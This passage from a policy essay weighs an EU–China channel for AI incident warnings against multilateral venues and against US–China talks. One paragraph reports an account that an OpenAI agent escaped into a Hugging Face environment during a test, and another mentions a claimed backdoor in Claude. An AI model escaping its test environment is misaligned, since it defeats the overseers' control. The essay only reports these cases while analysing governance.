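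The notice could also do harm if it identified the flaw in the control software, because Chinese state hackers could use the flaw before European water companies had fixed it. The EU would probably withhold that detail until the repairs were done, so Chinese water companies would get a vaguer warning. The EU most needs China's help in reaching the developer, and the bilateral line would still do that much faster than the summits or the UN.

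### Objections to a channel

Many Europeans will dislike sharing warnings with a government that censors its citizens. Abram thinks that, in regulating AI, European law mainly protects citizens from abuses by the state, while Chinese law empowers the state to protect the social and political order. China's 2025 security standards for generative AI list 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values". The drafters had dropped an early reference to deception, self-replication and help with weapons, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). The early-warning centre for "misuse" that Lu proposes could end up flagging dissidents.

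The usual reply is that a channel should cover only harms that both governments fear. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper arguing for British engagement with China, Scott Singer pointed out that no one wants a terrorist to be able to develop a bioweapon easily, whichever country built the model. This approach works for biological weapons and attacks on water systems. Abram also lists misinformation as a shared threat, but the CAC and a European court would disagree about what counts as misinformation, so a channel should probably leave it out.

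Leakage is a more serious objection to Lu's joint centre than to a contact line. Engineers who test models together see each other's methods, and perhaps each other's systems, whereas a one-page notice sent over a contact line reveals little more than the sender chooses to include.

Another objection is that Europe has too little to bargain with, since it depends on the United States, and partly on China, for chips, models and other components. Abram replies that the EU can still use the size of its market to impose rules on foreign companies, but warns against assuming that the world will copy European law. The EU has less leverage over open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little in Europe, and European companies that rely on the model would oppose a ban. France and Germany already worry about overregulation. To get a release postponed, the EU may therefore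 have to rely more on persuading the CAC that the danger is real than on threats.

China could also break off the talks during a trade dispute. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 over Taiwan, and the EU's digital dialogue with China has lapsed for years at a time. Supporters could keep the channel separate from the trade mechanism and leave it to technical staff, whose work attracts less attention than a ministerial visit. That would help, but either side could still stop responding. The UN is safer in this respect, because a quarrel between two members doesn't close it.

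Finally, Beijing might enjoy the prestige of a dialogue without committing to anything. Britain's and Canada's separate recent discussions with China about AI provide some evidence on this.

### What Britain and Canada got

Britain and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, and the participants seem to have included the right people. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Sun Xiaobo co-chaired it with Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office, and that officials attended from the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's industry ministry and Britain's technology department. The two sides agreed to keep communicating about global AI governance, carry out a UN digital agreement, and help developing countries build capacity. Much of the bilateral meeting's stated outcome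 was therefore support for multilateral work.

Concordia AI noted soon afterwards that Britain had not published an account, and could not confirm that anyone had discussed frontier AI risk. For a while, China's account was the only official one. If the EU is worried about lending Beijing prestige, it could avoid this by publishing its own account on the same day.

The dialogue probably met again a year later. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on Wednesday 20 May 2026 with the same two chairs. The first meeting was also on 20 May, but that was a Tuesday in 2025, and the later report gives Jones a different job title, which suggests that the matching date is not a mistake. The two sides again supported practical cooperation and agreed to stay in touch. Two weeks later, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper,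 listed AI among the areas in which Britain was willing to expand cooperation with China, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

The published accounts mention no joint test, contact line or shared definition of an incident. This is only moderate evidence against a bilateral channel, since governments might keep a contact line private. A second meeting would at least show that such a dialogue can last beyond its first year.

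Canada's talks were at a higher level and have produced even less that is specific to AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Canada's official account said that they would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance but named no coordinating body or timetable. The Associated Press report *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US* (Castillo, 2026) covered the meeting as a trade story and did not mention AI. The trade talks had produced specific terms, with Canada agreeing in January to cut its tariff on up to 49,000 Chinese electric vehicles a year from 100% to 6.1%.

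The day after meeting Xi, Carney told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, but EconoTimes found no indication of who would organise this. Like Jourová in 2023, Carney talked to China bilaterally and then argued for something larger.

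Canada may have made more relevant progress in January. The Prime Minister's office reported plans for senior-level talks with China on national security, including cybercrime. Officials who already discuss cybercrime would need to add little to their agenda to cover AI models that help hackers.

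## Can either route work without the United States?

Both routes can work without the United States for Chinese models and for agreeing on shared definitions, but neither would give Europe or China much influence over American companies' unreleased models.

The absence of the United States would seriously limit either route, because the leading frontier developers are American. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, including the EU. Companies in the two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. The Panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

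These shares are only a rough guide to who can build what. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies can rent computing power remotely. Chinese companies seem to have done this on a large scale. In November 2026 the US government tightened its limits on remote access and closed a loophole that had given access to billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). China's 15% therefore probably understates the computing power its developers have been able to use, and the US government can reduce their access.

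### What the United States has done in the larger venues

The United States has not boycotted the larger venues. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. That same month, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel, though the General Assembly approved them by a wide margin. Two of the 40 members are American.

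The United States took part at working level in the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, growing the economy and protecting liberty.

On 19 November 2026, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies, President Donald Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, Castillo and Kurtenbach reported. The wording is slightly uncertain because IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead, though Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) agrees with "globalist". The difference matters a little, since "globalist" regulation suggests the UN, whereas "robust" would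 also cover the EU's AI Act. Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The United States is more active in groups that leave China out. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, leads the supply-chain group Pax Silica, and took part in the June 2026 G7 summit in France, where discussions covered sharing information about AI incidents. This is bad for the multilateral route, because the United States is currently least active in venues that include both the EU and China.

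Domestic policy also limits what American diplomats could offer. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. An American delegation in Geneva or New York is therefore unlikely to accept mandatory licensing.

### The American line to Beijing

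While it holds back from global rules, the United States has been setting up its own bilateral channel with China. The two countries first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled because the two sides came to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but say the meeting was about military uses of AI.

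Singer considers the Geneva meeting a failure. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits it with Xi and President Joe Biden's affirmation that autumn that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. Still, the EU and China have not jointly said as much about any specific danger from AI.

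Official talks then stopped for about two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it could begin within four to eight weeks. It had not begun by early September, according to Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that ran the expert dialogues with Europeans, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). By then, Bessent had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, a Chinese vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in the American company Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude.

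The United States and China moved quickly after that. In New York, their economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. After the visit, the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and said the next round of talks would be in November.

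Little is known about how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Bessent described the channel as one the two countries were still establishing. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place or that the channel was open.

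Xiao writes that during a test by the American company OpenAI, one of its agents reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain it. Without agreed definitions, one official might call that a serious loss of control and another a software bug that a company had already fixed. Unless the two governments agree in advance on how to classify such cases, the people responsible for the line will have to decide under pressure whether to use it.

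### Should Europe leave it to the two AI powers?

Singer argues that a global conversation on AI safety needs the United States and China "to build the foundation for everyone else". One could infer that the EU should support the US–China talks rather than spend effort on its own channel with China, though the article does not discuss Europe.

There is a good case that both routes need the United States. If the United States and China agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, the method would reach the companies that build almost all of the leading models. An agreement between the EU and China would directly reach only the Chinese companies among them. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, goes further and argues that only China and the United States can drive other countries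 towards effective governance. The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarised also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

But the EU might not want to build on the American–Chinese talks. MacCarthy and Schonander, who support the talks, want them to be an exchange of technical advice, without a treaty or shared norms. They suggest that the talks could later grow into a wider network of regulators, but they want any global forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory". The EU could use better tests from the talks to enforce its AI Act, but it couldn't expect them to produce binding rules for anyone else.

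Europe would also be left out of a direct line between Washington and Beijing. If an American official warned Beijing about a model, Brussels would hear of it only if one of the two governments chose to pass the warning on. The United States could do so through the network of safety institutes, but it is not obliged to. Some Chinese experts also worry about exclusion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, though Cai is mainly concerned about developing countries.

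The EU can support the American–Chinese talks without waiting for them. If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an AI incident, the EU could adopt the same definition, so that one report would make sense in all three places. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, has proposed extending the American–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including France, which would bring in one EU member.

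### A European line as insurance

American reluctance can also be an argument for a European line to Beijing. The US–China channel depends heavily on two presidents, and either could suspend it over sanctions or Taiwan. A working EU–China line might then be the only official way to pass a warning between China and a large Western market. The EU could also keep raising loss of control in its own talks when American officials would rather avoid the subject. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to Euractiv's German-language report *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal*.

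This argument was stronger in August 2026 than it is now. The United States still opposes global regulation, but it has agreed to exchange warnings with China, so an EU–China channel would be the second of its kind. A second channel is still worth having if the first is fragile, as Xiao's account of sanctions threats and mutual suspicion suggests.

An EU–China channel would protect much better against dangerous Chinese models than against American ones. European testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, and the Chinese authorities can put pressure on its developer. The EU may have nothing to report about an unreleased American model, because it may not know what the model can do.

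In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. To help them protect their systems, it shared Mythos with a group of organisations that grew to 150 in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June it released Fable, a version with added safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. An EU official speaking to Beijing that month could have shared little about Mythos 5 beyond what was already in the news.

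The same episode makes Europeans cautious about annoying Washington, because it showed that the US government could cut off foreign users of a leading model within days. Many members of Pax Silica now want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Pax Silica is the most visible constraint on a separate European approach to China. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The EU joined as a result of the group's second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, along with Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and six countries outside the Union, which brought the group to 24 signatories. Beijing could now see the EU less as a separate partner and more as a member of an American camp. Before the EU joined, Lu Chuanying had hoped it would help China oppose such American-led groups.

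It is less clear how much this constrains the EU in practice. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and deals with supply chains, and several of the experts questioned what the group has to offer, since it has published no framework or roadmap. Its stated purpose does not prevent members from warning China about a dangerous model. China also kept talking to the EU, and their new trade mechanism first met three days after the Pax Silica summit ended, with export controls on the agenda. If China was willing to hold those talks, it would probably accept a contact line on safety too.

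Membership probably limits what European officials can discuss with China more than whether they can talk at all. They could notify China that a model helps people attack water systems. They would find it much harder to offer shared computing power or joint work on chips, or to sign a text criticising American export controls. A European channel would therefore have to be narrow, which it should be anyway for security reasons.

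### Keeping a seat for the United States

A supporter of the multilateral route could argue that Europe should put its effort where the United States can rejoin. A future American president could send a minister to the Global Dialogue without negotiating entry. An EU–China pact would exclude the United States, and it might harden American opposition by making AI safety look like a project of America's rivals. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances.

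The United States can still return to the multilateral venues, but that option may not last until a new administration takes office. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The next two AI summits will take place before then, and the Global Dialogue might also have ended unless the General Assembly extends its mandate beyond May 2027. The EU's members could vote for an extension, which would do more to keep a US return possible than avoiding Beijing would.

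Waiting until 2029 would also leave Europe and China without a way to warn each other in the meantime. If models keep improving at their present rate, they will be far more capable by then than they are today.

Some kinds of agreement could plausibly provoke an American backlash. If the EU and China signed a pact on common rules for frontier models and asked other countries to adopt it, American officials could fairly call it the sort of international regulation that Trump attacked in Shenzhen. They might respond with trade pressure or tighter limits on access to American models. A contact line for incidents is much less provocative, because the United States has agreed to set up one of its own. Washington might still object, since governments often dislike allies doing what they themselves do. The EU could reduce that risk by telling American officials about the line before it opened and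 by using the same format for its warnings.
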